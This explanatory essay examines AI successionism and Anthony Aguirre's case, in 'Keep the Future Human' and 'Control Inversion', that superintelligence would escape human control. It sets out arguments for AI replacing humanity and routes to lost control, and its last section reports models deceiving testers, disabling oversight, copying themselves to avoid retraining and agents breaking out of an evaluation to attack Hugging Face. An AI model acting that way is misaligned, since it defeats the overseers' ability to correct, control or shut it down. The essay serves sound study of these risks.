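# Anthony Aguirre's case against replacing humanity with AI

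## What is AI successionism, and how did Aguirre come to oppose it?

AI successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or even good, for artificial minds to replace humanity. Replacement can mean extinction, but in some versions people live on, perhaps very comfortably, while machines run the world. Most defenders have in mind a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than human experts and institutions at nearly all intellectual tasks. The idea goes back at least to the roboticist Hans Moravec in the 1980s, but the term is newer. In an October newsletter post, *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) described it as recently "making the rounds".

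Torres quotes a definition from the journalist Sigal Samuel, who reported on a New York symposium on the subject for Vox in 2026. In Samuel's account, successionists see AI as "our rightful heir". Because AIs could become our moral superiors, successionists think it is wrong to restrain them or even to align them with human values (to make them reliably pursue what people want). They believe humanity should hand over the world to AI, even if humans go extinct as a result.

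Successionism can involve three claims, which need different arguments. The first is a forecast that machines will end up in charge, whatever anyone prefers. Alan Turing made this forecast in 1951, when he wrote that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", though nothing in the remark suggests that he welcomed the prospect. The second is that succession would be permissible if the successors were good enough, meaning that it would be no tragedy and would wrong nobody. The third and boldest is that people ought to bring succession about.

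Someone can believe the forecast and hate it, or embrace the goal but doubt the forecast, fearing that the AI we get will be a poor successor or that we'll get none. But in practice the forecast strongly affects the other two, because if nobody can prevent succession, we can only discuss what sort of successor to have.

### The arguments for succession

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observes that humans inherit things through both genes and culture, and that culture has come to carry more and more of what makes us what we are. He argues that machines will be able to carry all of it without genes. In his view, this makes them our offspring in the sense that matters, and their taking over is what happens between generations anyway. The children of our minds will eventually seek their own fortunes "while we, their aged parents, silently fade away". The argument relies on a common attitude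 among parents, few of whom think it a disaster that their children will outlive and outdo them. Moravec asks why the material the children are made of should change that.

Moravec also predicted that machines would replace people, because he thought machines merely as clever as people would beat them in any open competition. By the time of *Robot* (1999), he supported this outcome, writing that we should give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

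The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of AI by trial, error and reward), takes the same view on a cosmic scale. "We should not resist succession, but embrace and prepare for it," he said in a 2023 talk entitled "AI Succession". He laid out his forecast most explicitly in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that succession to AI, or to people augmented by AI, is more or less inevitable for four reasons: humanity has no single government or shared view that could decide the matter for everyone; researchers will work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent things will tend to acquire resources and power.

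Sutton's case also includes a separate value judgment. He divides the history of the universe into a few great stages, from dust to stars to planets to life, and thinks we are now moving from a world of things that replicate to a world of things that minds design. Living creatures copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed intelligences could be understood and deliberately improved. Sutton thinks people should take pride in having started this transition. He also thinks it is partly up to us whether we regard the new minds as part of humanity or as strangers. The four steps could all be true without justifying this attitude, since a process can be cosmic in scale and still be bad for those it displaces.

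A third argument is that what matters is how much value a mind can hold, and that human minds are very unlikely to be the upper limit. This argument doesn't depend on kinship or evolution. The astronomer Martin Rees gives a conditional version in *On the Future* (2018). If the machines that come after us are zombies, with no conscious experience, a future given over to them looks bleak. If they are conscious, "why should we not welcome the prospect of their future hegemony?" The Sun will burn for billions more years, and Rees finds it implausible that nothing could surpass humans in that time.

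Dan Faggella, who runs the research firm Emerj, turns the conditional into a goal. His "worthy successor" is a posthuman intelligence "so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, determine the future path of life. He argues that we think more is at stake in a human life than in an insect's because a person can experience, understand and create so much more. By the same reasoning, there should be minds as far above ours as ours are above insects', and insisting that the scale stops at us looks like vanity. Faggella says a worthy successor must be conscious and must keep opening up new powers and forms of value, which he calls autopoiesis (self-making), a term from biology.

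This is the most demanding version of successionism and I suspect, for that reason, the hardest to dismiss.

This is the most demanding version of successionism and, probably for that reason, the hardest to dismiss. It rules out a great many possible successors. The running order of the writer Robert Wright's January 2026 interview with Faggella, in *AI After Us* (Wright and Faggella, 2026), lists one segment on whether Faggella is a "successionist" at all and another on succession scenarios to avoid. Because this version requires successors to be conscious, the case for it also depends on something nobody can yet test for.

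### How far the view reaches

The best-known argument over succession took place at a party, between Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk. Max Tegmark, a physicist who was there, writes in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page defended digital life as the natural and desirable next stage of cosmic evolution. Musk kept asking how Page could be sure that it wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Page called him a "specieist", someone who gives a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Press accounts usually place the exchange at Musk's birthday celebrations in 2015, though Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk describes a very similar argument in 2013. Page has not defended the position in print, so the evidence for it is other people's recollections. Musk later cited the argument as one of his reasons for helping to found OpenAI.

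In 2014 Musk wrote that he hoped humanity was "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup, then passes control to it and has nothing further to do. On October 5, 2026, Musk used the comparison approvingly, posting on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

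The post drew more than five million views, and Torres (2026) collects some of the reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk's endgame was finally clear. Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to have said that we are building a successor species. All three are right that Musk's post describes humanity as valuable for what it starts up. It is less certain that Musk also meant people should disappear. He named a condition for success but didn't say what happens to the bootloader afterwards, so his words fit a loss of control better than extinction.

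Others would hand over control but reject the rest of successionism. That same week, the blogger Scott Alexander published an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Torres also discusses. Alexander wants scientists to have the time and money to solve alignment first, but he thinks a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". According to Torres, people in "AI 2040", the scenario behind Alexander's preferred plan, willingly give all the power to trustworthy AIs. Alexander isn't a successionist by Samuel's definition, because he insists on aligning AI with human values, but people would no longer run the world he hopes for.

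### Torres's objection to the word

Torres thinks the label is misleading because readers will assume AI successionism is the only form of "pro-extinctionism" in Silicon Valley. Torres describes AI successionists as wanting autonomous machines, built from scratch, that would displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island". A second group dislikes that idea and wants to become the successors themselves. They hope an aligned superintelligence will let them merge with machines or upload their minds, so that a transformed branch of the human lineage inherits the universe. Torres argues that both outcomes would end our biological species.

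The distinction is useful, but it doesn't divide people as neatly as Torres suggests. Moravec belongs on both sides. *Mind Children* describes robot descendants and, in a famous passage, a robot surgeon that transfers a conscious patient's mind into a machine, layer by layer. Sutton's forecast covers augmented people as well as AI.

Torres's case is weaker when it names members of the second group. Torres describes a first step of creating or becoming a posthuman species and a second of letting it replace humanity, and grants that someone could accept the first and refuse the second, which Torres calls the "coexistence view". Torres considers coexistence implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans could put to other purposes. That may be right, but it is a prediction about where a policy leads, and Torres uses it to classify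 people by what they want. Torres lists Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for writing that digital minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", while conceding that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out. If Torres's prediction is right, Amodei is badly mistaken about the consequences of something he finds attractive, but it doesn't follow that he favours extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, is a better example, since Torres quotes him wondering aloud whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around.

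### Aguirre and his essay

Anthony Aguirre came to AI from cosmology. At the University of California, Santa Cruz, he has worked on eternal inflation, the theory that the early universe's burst of expansion never stops everywhere at once. His book *Cosmological Koans* (2019) introduces physics to general readers through Zen-style riddles. He co-founded the forecasting site Metaculus. In 2014, he、Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that he now leads. In March 2023, the institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but the laboratories carried on.

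Eight months later, Aguirre (2023) made a much larger demand in an essay he posted in November 2023, "Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future". The gates stand for a line that he thinks AI development should not cross. Beyond it lie superintelligence and AGI, which in his 2025 usage means AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the top human level. An inhuman future is one in which AI, rather than people, decides what happens. He posted revised versions on the preprint server arXiv in February and September 2024, and a fourth version in March 2025 under its current title, *Keep the Future Human*. In the new subtitle, he promises to explain "What We Should Build Instead".

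Aguirre changed the ending as well as the title. He closes an earlier version by saying that humanity should choose not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI: "Not now, perhaps not ever." In 2025 he drops that sentence from the close and writes that we can build amazing AI tools "without building a successor species". He also answers the forecast more sharply, calling the inevitability of such AI "a choice masquerading as fate", whereas he had earlier said that building it was in no way inevitable.

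Aguirre's argument about a successor species starts with jobs. Lesser AI could already make workers more productive, but he says companies want AGI because it can replace workers one for one. He says he can attest that people in the industry freely admit this in private. The final chapter extends the point to the species. Machines would take over most of the important things people do, and before long might replace us "as architects of civilization and the future". He reminds readers that the last other minds on Earth that spoke and built technology were the Neanderthals, who died out some 40,000 years ago, wholly or partly because of us.

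Aguirre isn't replying to Moravec or Sutton in any of this. He names no defender of succession in the 2025 text's chapters on the race to AGI, the loss of control and the final choice. He quotes Turing's line about machines taking control as a warning. He comes closest to addressing defenders of succession in a footnote, where he invites unnamed "proponents of leaning into such a singularity" to reflect that singularities in physics crush whatever falls into them.

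Aguirre also lists ten things he thinks the people pursuing superintelligence really have in mind, including cures for disease, an end to ageing, new energy sources, human upgrades and mind uploads. The tenth is power, which he says is missing from the usual list. He doesn't list a wish to be succeeded by AI. Torres's second group hopes for upgrades and uploads, which Aguirre considers double-edged technologies that would be incredibly difficult to manage if they arrived suddenly. So he attributes the danger mostly to people who expect to stay in charge and, in his view, won't. Readers have to piece together any disagreement between him and Sutton or Faggella from what each of them has written.

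## What is an "inhuman future", and why reject one that goes well?

Aguirre calls a future "inhuman" if machines are in charge, even if people are healthy, rich and on excellent terms with them. The idea rests on a distinction he makes in *The choice before us*, the closing chapter of the 2025 essay, between replacing people in what they *do* (thinking, planning, deciding, creating) and replacing them in what they *are*, civilisation's architects.

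Delegating work can gradually become giving up control. A town that hires an architect and a builder still decides whether it wants a library. If it lets the contractors decide that too, and then lets them pick the town council, it has little control left. Aguirre expects AI to lead humanity through this whole process, largely by repeatedly giving good advice, until the human role is reduced to clicking "yes, go ahead".

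Aguirre uses images to convey the loss, and they don't all support the same conclusion. In the best case, he compares us to children: "We would be spoiled, but spoiled children." He accepts that we would be comfortable but objects to our having the status of children. Scott Alexander also warns about a permanent childhood, but he uses the image for the opposite purpose. Both men think humanity ought to grow up, but they disagree about whether handing over the world would count as doing so.

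Aguirre uses the Neanderthals as his example of the worst case. He says that perhaps our ancestors gave them "extra trinkets for a while as well". In February 2024 he said that we "probably" caused their extinction, but in 2025 he dropped the "probably". The older wording was better, since archaeologists still argue over how much climate, small numbers and interbreeding contributed. In any case, the Neanderthals are evidence about whether a less capable species survives, not about whether being looked after would be bad.

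His remark about culture differs again, because it involves no takeover. Aguirre wrote in 2024 that AI could effectively end human culture once nonhuman minds create, mediate or curate nearly all the text, music and film that most people consume. "Curate" sets a low bar, since recommendation algorithms already select much of what people watch. In 2025 he added that safeguards inside AI systems won't prevent this, because it would result from companies profitably selling uses that the safeguards permit. People would still govern themselves in such a world, but they would no longer create most of what they read and hear.

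In the 2024 version, Aguirre said that we would have "replaced ourselves as the dominant species on Earth". The 2025 version goes further and calls the machines themselves a "second species" or a "replacement species". This makes the Neanderthal comparison easier to draw, but it also concedes something to the other side, because a new species is the kind of thing Moravec thought we could be proud of as parents, while nobody feels that way about a product that has gone out of control.

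### Hoel's inhuman future

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel used the same phrase in a different sense about a year and a half before Aguirre's first version, in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, a spring 2022 essay in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel treats keeping humanity human as a moral axiom. He thinks humanness is good in itself, which is why *Brave New World* is a dystopia even though everyone in it is happy. He also thinks our ethics stops working for beings too unlike us. For example, murder would mean very little to a digital mind that could copy itself without limit.

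Hoel's rough test is whether a future civilisation could still appreciate Shakespeare. Gene-edited superhumans fail it because they would despise him as a Neanderthal. Individuals merged into one planetary mind also fail. AI fails because it may have no conscious experience, in which case a machine's praise of Shakespeare would mean no more than the same words sprayed on a wall.

Hoel and Aguirre would disagree about some futures. If people exactly like us still read *Hamlet* but lived under the permanent rule of a kindly AI, they would pass Hoel's test, but Aguirre's objection would apply in full. If people freely edited their own genes over several centuries until Shakespeare bored them, Hoel would be horrified, but Aguirre's complaint about who decides would have little force, since people made the decision. Unlike Aguirre's, Hoel's objection to AI also weakens if the machines turn out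 to be conscious.

Hoel's reasoning also has a problem. If we can't make moral judgements about inhuman societies, we can't judge that they would be bad, yet he calls each of them a horror. His case therefore rests entirely on his claim that humanness is valuable in itself, and he admits that what counts as human is "awfully subjective". One reader replied that humanness is the first thing we should get rid of, because short-sighted human instincts are wiping out other species and threaten our own. Aguirre avoids this dispute because he can think human nature is rather poor and still want humans to be the ones who improve it.

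### The argument, step by step

Aguirre's case against an inhuman future runs roughly as follows.

1. If AI companies carry on as they are, they will build AGI and then superintelligence.
2. People could not control a superintelligence.
3. A superintelligence that people couldn't control would decide what happens to the world, people included.
4. It might destroy people or treat them badly, which would be a catastrophe.
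5. It might treat them well, but even so "the future would belong to it, not us".
6. Losing the future in this way would be a grave loss, even to people who are treated well.
7. People can get almost everything they want from AI without building AGI or superintelligence.
8. So people should not build them, at least under anything like present conditions.

The second premise depends on Aguirre's view that competition and differences in speed would defeat any human overseer. He doesn't state the sixth in these words, but the argument needs something like it. Without it, premise 4 still gives a strong reason for caution, but that reason weakens as the risk falls, and someone convinced that the AI would be kind would have no objection left. A defender of a worthy successor can accept premises 1 to 5 and ask why what the fifth describes would be so bad.

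### Would it matter, if the machines were kind?

For the most part Aguirre assumes the sixth premise. He allows that a world full of powerful, uncontrolled AI "might end up being a good world for humans to be in", but objects that it wouldn't be our world and treats this as decisive. In a footnote he supports the hopeful claim by pointing out that humans treat at least some other species well, though he asks readers not to think about factory farms. He offers no such support for the objection. In the closing chapter he introduces our replacement as architects of the future as a case of things not going well at all, which classifies losing self-government as bad before considering how the people in that world are doing.

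Aguirre comes closest to an argument when he talks about countries. He says that if humanity loses control to AI, the American government loses America, the Chinese Communist Party loses China, and the same goes for India, France, Brazil and every other country. He presumably means to alarm governments, but the point also works as an appeal to consistency. Colonial officials often defended their rule by pointing to the roads and courts they had built, and few people now think that better ones would have justified it. Anyone who agrees with them already accepts premise 6 on a smaller scale.

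A successionist can reply that real empires were greedy and ignorant of the people they ruled, and that we value self-government because it protects us from such rulers. With a wise and kind ruler, we would no longer need that protection. Aguirre's argument therefore requires self-government to be good apart from its results. Plenty of people would agree that it is. An adult seems to have lost something if a brilliant friend makes all her decisions for her, even correctly. It's much harder to say how much she has lost, and Aguirre never says how much self-government matters compared with other goods. If rule by AI meant that no child ever again died of malaria, the value in premise 6 would have to be very great to justify refusing. He doesn't treat that value as absolute, since he accepts that people could one day choose to hand over control.

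One could also fairly ask how much self-government humanity has now. Aguirre warns that we will be no more able to turn off the AI systems running things than we can turn off oil companies, social media or capitalism. If those are already beyond anyone's control, we have less to lose than he suggests. The best answer is probably that changing such things is very hard but sometimes happens. In another footnote, he points out that people drove the upheavals we now endorse, such as extending rights to new groups, because they wanted to make things better. Under a superintelligence, people could want such a change and have no way to make it.

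In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) explains in more detail what would be missing. She describes someone at a big AI lab who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently, which he said wasn't his preferred outcome but was better than everyone dying. Teslo says she has little to offer people who welcome extinction, and argues with those who want humanity to survive but let AI direct its future. Her main example is Alexander, who would let a godlike and fully aligned AI arrange the world as it saw fit. Teslo can't see what democracy would mean in that world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also asks how people would stay useful to one another once human labour had permanently ended.

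That last worry adds something to Aguirre's case because nearly everyone has somebody who needs them, while most people never take part in decisions about the future of civilisation and might not miss the power to do so. But no longer being needed is a different loss from the one in premise 6, and it could happen under a human government that automated all the jobs.

The most direct challenge to premise 6 comes from people who think human direction is itself a moral danger. One writer for Forethought, a research organisation, worries that AIs might lock in the moral beliefs of 21st-century humans. The writer argues that if we hand off to AI, we should choose systems that philosophise carefully and act on their conclusions, even where these depart from current practice. Someone could accept that advice and still oppose any handoff, as the writer notes. But Aguirre's own joke about factory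 farms shows why the worry is reasonable. Self-government includes the freedom to go on doing terrible things, including to animals that have no say.

### Who agreed to this?

Aguirre gives two further reasons, neither of which depends on premise 6. The first is consent. Whatever the merits of a handover, a few companies are making decisions that could bring one about for everyone. He calls it "deeply wrong" that nearly all of humanity is left out of the discussion. In 2024 he also wrote that closing the gates matches what the public wants.

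The most detailed evidence is a survey of 2,000 US adults that his own institute published in October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that the pollsters described superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They added that proponents promise enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. Transformer reported, in a story on that month's public call for a ban on superintelligence, that 30% of respondents said superhuman AI should never be developed. A further 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. In the institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

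The survey touches on premise 6. In it, 65% called the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and just under a quarter called it a bad one. But Bryson Gillette also found that 67% thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, and 58% said the same of ending disease, ageing and death. The institute's summary names "replacement" and "extinction" as top reasons against, but all six risks scored between 61% and 66%, so the ranking means little.

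Later polls point the same way. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The same share thought this about protecting American workers, according to the polling centre's own write-up (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), so many respondents may have had everyday problems in mind. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) survey, conducted in June and July, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much.

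Nobody asked these people about succession. A person can think AI is moving too fast because of jobs or deepfakes and have no opinion on whether a conscious machine should replace humanity. A successionist like Faggella, who worries about getting the wrong successor, could say the same. Verasight came closer in *People worry AI could dominate humans*, for which it asked 1,509 US adults in the summer of 2025 how concerned they were about "AI dominating humans". About 41% were extremely or very concerned, 28% somewhat and 25% not at all. But "dominating" suggests a tyrant rather than the benefactor successionists have in mind.

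Public opinion looks unsettled on deeper questions. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), at Elon University, asked how dealing with AI chatbots and similar systems would change "the essence of being human" by 2035. Only 9% expected change mostly for the better and 25% mostly for the worse, while 41% expected both in fairly equal measure and 20% didn't know. People seem surer about AI's role in particular decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey in which 72% of US adults had used a major AI tool, though they were far less comfortable with AI that makes decisions about them.

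This may be enough for Aguirre's purposes. His complaint is that people haven't agreed to a handover, which is true whether or not they have thought about one. Sutton's observation that nobody can decide for humanity as a whole helps Aguirre, because it means that nobody can authorise a handover on humanity's behalf either. But if people did one day agree, this objection would no longer apply, and he would have only premise 6 left. The October 2025 call for a ban, which his institute organised, would allow the ban to be lifted given "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus on safety. American polls also can't show what the other 95% of humanity would say about a handover.

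### Waiting and rushing

Aguirre's other reason is that a handover probably can't be undone. He argues that almost everyone will still get the benefits of AI if people wait until it is safe, while rushing could mean "lights out for all of us", a phrase he borrows from OpenAI's Sam Altman.

In an example with invented numbers, a good handover scores 100, a disastrous one scores 0, and a future that people go on running scores 40. A handover has a 70% chance of going well, and delaying a good one lowers its score by 5 points.

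| Policy | Handover would go well (70%) | Handover would go badly (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over now | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Wait, find out which, then decide | 95 | 40 | 78.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, hand over anyway | 95 | 0 | 66.5 |

A good handover scores far higher here than continued human rule, which grants the successionists premise 6. Waiting is still the better choice, so a careful successionist should find this part of Aguirre's case appealing.

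The result depends most on the assumption that people learn something while they wait. In the bottom row they don't, and handing over now is better than waiting. This is a serious problem if the successor has to be conscious, because nobody knows how to test for that and a few decades of research may not change it. Even if people do learn, with these numbers handing over now is better if there is more than about an 11% chance that a war or a less careful developer ruins everything in the meantime.

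In the table, a bad handover also can't be reversed. If people could retake control and end up with 30 points instead of 0, handing over now would average 79 and come out slightly ahead. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* considers what such a "handback" would require. People would have to keep their decision-making institutions, but the commenter doubts that this would be enough and sees atrophy as the larger risk. A parliament that has approved an AI's proposals for fifty years would still have its rules of procedure, but perhaps no members who had ever worked out a budget.

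## Why does Aguirre think people would lose control, and what would keep it?

Aguirre thinks people are much more likely to lose control of AI without deciding to than to hand it over deliberately, and that this could happen even if the engineers did their job well. He argues that if a superhuman AI doesn't do what its operators tell it to do, people have lost control of it, whether it is hostile or kind. If it does, he expects competition among the owners of such systems to gradually erode people's control or start a war.

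### Four ways to lose control

The most familiar way people could lose control is for alignment to fail. Engineers can train a model to say some things and not others, and the model can learn what people care about. But Aguirre says nobody has a method, even in theory, for making it care too. He compares such a system to a high-functioning psychopath, who knows what counts as wrong and behaves well when it suits him. Even an AI told to make money or reduce pollution has reason to seek resources and influence and to avoid being switched off, because these help it achieve its goal. Companies pursuing profit similarly end up lobbying against the rules that bind them.

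*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) argues that there is no compelling reason why AI must be beyond people's ability to understand and modify. Complex software and living organisms also take several specialists to decipher, yet we regard them as things people can understand and modify. This is a fair point about AI in general, but it is less reassuring about the AI that companies sell, which they grow through training and can't read like a program.

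If alignment succeeds and an AI reliably does good, it will sometimes have to refuse a bad order, because the people giving orders aren't always good. Aguirre points out that this already happens on a small scale, since ChatGPT won't design a poison, even for an OpenAI employee. A far more capable system with the same values would do what it believed was best for people against their explicit wishes.

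Aguirre's second route, in which an AI refuses orders, is the weakest of his four as it stands, because people would lose control only if the AI also resisted correction. An AI could refuse some orders and still let people correct it or shut it down, just as a pharmacist can refuse to fill a forged prescription without taking over the hospital. Researchers call this openness to correction corrigibility. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) likens it to a constitutional limit, under which the more capable party accepts that others can narrow or revoke its mandate. Nobody yet knows whether corrigibility can be built into a system clever enough to resist correction. Even a benevolent AI would have a decent motive for resisting if it were confident that its operators meant to replace it with something worse.

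His third route begins with an AI that obeys. If one bank has an officer read every loan file while a competitor approves loans in a second, the slower bank will lose its customers or stop reading the files. Aguirre expects the same pressure on chief executives and military commanders whose rivals use AI to make faster and better decisions. Each step of delegation makes sense, but the process ends with people approving plans they couldn't evaluate if they tried, even if nobody wants that result.

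*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organisation may keep the authority to shut an AI system down but have no acceptable way of running essential services afterwards. For example, a water company could switch off its AI and discover that none of its remaining staff know which valves to open.

The last route is war. A very powerful, obedient AI would benefit whoever owned it and frighten everyone else. Aguirre asks what the Chinese government would think if the US government seemed about to get one, or what either government would think if a private company did. He sees four ways for such a race to end: somebody stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the racers destroy one another's capacity to continue, or they all carry on to superintelligence. Stopping the race peacefully would take an agreement that doesn't yet exist. Winning it would mean disarming nuclear powers,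 which have strong reasons to attack first. The faster everyone races, the less care they can take to keep control of the AI, which leads back to the first route.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a more hopeful view of the same rivalry in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. MAIM, or "mutual assured AI malfunction", is the idea that states will hold back from a dash for superintelligence because they expect rivals to sabotage it. If that worked, fear of sabotage would produce the restraint Aguirre wants. But deterrence depends on each side knowing roughly how close the other has come, which is difficult because the owners of a large data centre can hide what they are training there much more easily than the data centre itself.

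In the first three routes, AI ends up in charge, while the fourth, war, could leave nobody in charge. A successionist might reply that the risk of war is an argument against rivalry between states and has little to do with AI. Aguirre would probably accept this and say that AI will arrive while states are rivals.

### The slow chief executive and the fern

All of this assumes that people couldn't monitor the AI and step in when necessary. Aguirre uses two analogies to explain why he thinks they couldn't. In the first, you are the chief executive of a large company. You can't follow everything, but with good staff you can understand the big picture and make the main decisions. Suppose everyone else in the company works 100 times as fast as you. One working day for you is 100 for them, so a report you request on Monday morning is about five months out of date by Tuesday, and you miss about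 four years of work if you take a fortnight's holiday.

The staff in this story are still human, and you could understand any one of their decisions if you had the time. In Aguirre's other analogy, that understanding is impossible. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if a bylaw required the company to do what the fern wants, the fern is so much slower and more limited than the company that it wouldn't be in control. He also wonders how long the bylaw would last.

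He extends the story in a footnote to mock the plan of using each generation of AI to align the next. The fern charms a six-year-old with its fronds. The child writes instructions for a slightly older child, who does the same for an older one, and the chain continues through a college graduate and a manager to the head of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but Aguirre thinks the company will serve the fern only as far as its bosses happen to care about ferns. Even if there were ten handovers and each preserved 95% of what the fern wanted, about 60% would survive. A chain can lose less than that if whoever started it can inspect the final result and send back bad work, but the fern can't do that.

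### What Ashby's law does and doesn't prove

Aguirre thinks these comparisons have a formal basis in the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby set out in the 1950s. "Variety" here means the number of distinct states something can be in. The law applies to a controller that answers each disturbance with one of a fixed set of responses. In its standard version, the controller always identifies the disturbance correctly, and different disturbances met with the same response lead to different outcomes. The number of distinct outcomes then can't be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

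Ashby wrote that only variety can destroy variety. If a controller has 4 responses to 64 disturbances, at least one response must deal with 16 or more of them. By assumption, disturbances that get the same response each produce a different outcome, so at least 16 different outcomes remain whatever the controller chooses. To make every outcome the same, it would need 64 responses.

Aguirre's paraphrase is that a control system needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has degrees of freedom. He offers this as a rough statement, but it is much stronger than the law. A thermostat has two responses, on and off, while the air in a room has trillions upon trillions of moving molecules. The thermostat still controls the room well because the position of each molecule doesn't matter. In the numerical example, 4 responses are enough if all 16 remaining outcomes are acceptable.

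A controller needs only enough variety to govern the outcomes it cares about. Achterbergh and Vriens (2010), in *Organizations*, a textbook treatment of Ashby, describe regulating a system as influencing it so that it behaves "properly", which leaves open how much of its behaviour matters. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) build on a similar idea in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, people could remain in control of what they care about, such as a dependable food supply, without directly controlling every AI involved.

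Chin and colleagues keep Ashby's law as one of four conditions for control. The other three are that someone can set and change the goals, that a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening works, and that the goals of the various parts agree well enough with the overall goal. The fern fails the first of these three, because it can't form a goal for General Motors or notice that the company has ignored it. People can do both, so the fern is a poor analogy for them and the slow chief executive is a much better one.

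Company boards are a real example of this. Directors may meet six or eight times a year to oversee tens of thousands of employees, and they couldn't explain most of what those employees do. They manage by watching a few things that matter, such as cash, legal trouble and the performance of the chief executive, whom they can dismiss. This is a serious objection to Aguirre's claim that the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact", and Ashby's law is not enough to establish that claim.

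But boards succeed under conditions that a superintelligence might remove. Directors get their figures from auditors who are as clever as the managers, and the managers can go to prison. Even so, Enron's board waived the company's conflict-of-interest rules to let its finance chief run partnerships that did business with Enron, and those partnerships helped hide the losses that sank the company. A board, unlike a thermometer, may be monitoring someone who is trying to deceive it. That person will look for states that the board mistakes for acceptable ones, and a mind much better at this than any auditor would find more of them. So Aguirre's conclusion depends less on the number of knobs than on whether the AI's goals differ from ours, which is again the question of alignment.

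### "Control Inversion"

Aguirre returned to the question in November 2025 in a longer paper, *Control Inversion*. The work left him "more convinced than ever" that people would not have meaningful control of superintelligence on the current path, according to *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), a newsletter from his own organisation, the Future of Life Institute.

In the paper, Aguirre says control is meaningful only if people can understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three arguments that they couldn't do this with a superintelligence. First, control is adversarial, so it would pit people against something faster and more strategic than they are. Second, even with perfect alignment, the gap in speed and depth of thought would make control impossible or meaningless.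 Third, companies and countries in a race would fail to apply whatever controls they had.

The paper returns to the analogy of the slow chief executive, who now runs at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company, or ten working weeks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, highlighted this part in his review of the paper in *Import AI 435*. In Clark's (2025) account, the well-meaning staff find bureaucratic ways to work around a boss who is hardly ever available, until the company runs itself. Clark found this "quite persuasive", which is notable because his company is building such systems. This version also repairs a weakness in the original analogy, since even an AI with goals very close to ours might bypass us simply because waiting for us would slow it down so much.

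The list of five abilities makes Aguirre's thesis easier to test but also easier to prove, because people lose "meaningful control" if they lack any one of the five. People might keep the power to shut an AI down long after they stopped understanding it, just as a train passenger who understands nothing about locomotives can still pull the emergency brake. That power would be very valuable even without the understanding.

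Aguirre thinks superintelligence would absorb power from its makers, rather than give them power as a tool does. Winning the race would therefore only determine who released it. He concludes that even a government that cares only about its own strength should want to stop, though he says the paper isn't meant to advocate any policy. He allows that controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory, if developers used formally verified systems and expanded the systems' abilities gradually and with extreme care. To do this, companies would have to almost completely reverse how they work now.

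### What happened in 2026

When Aguirre wrote the 2025 essay, his evidence of AI misbehaviour came largely from evaluations, in which models had deceived their testers, tried to disable oversight or copied themselves elsewhere to avoid retraining. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation went beyond the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

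This fits Aguirre's first route fairly well. The harmless-sounding aim of doing well in a test led to a break-in that nobody had asked for. It doesn't show that the agents wanted power for its own sake or that people could no longer stop them. OpenAI could still pause training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days that autumn, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

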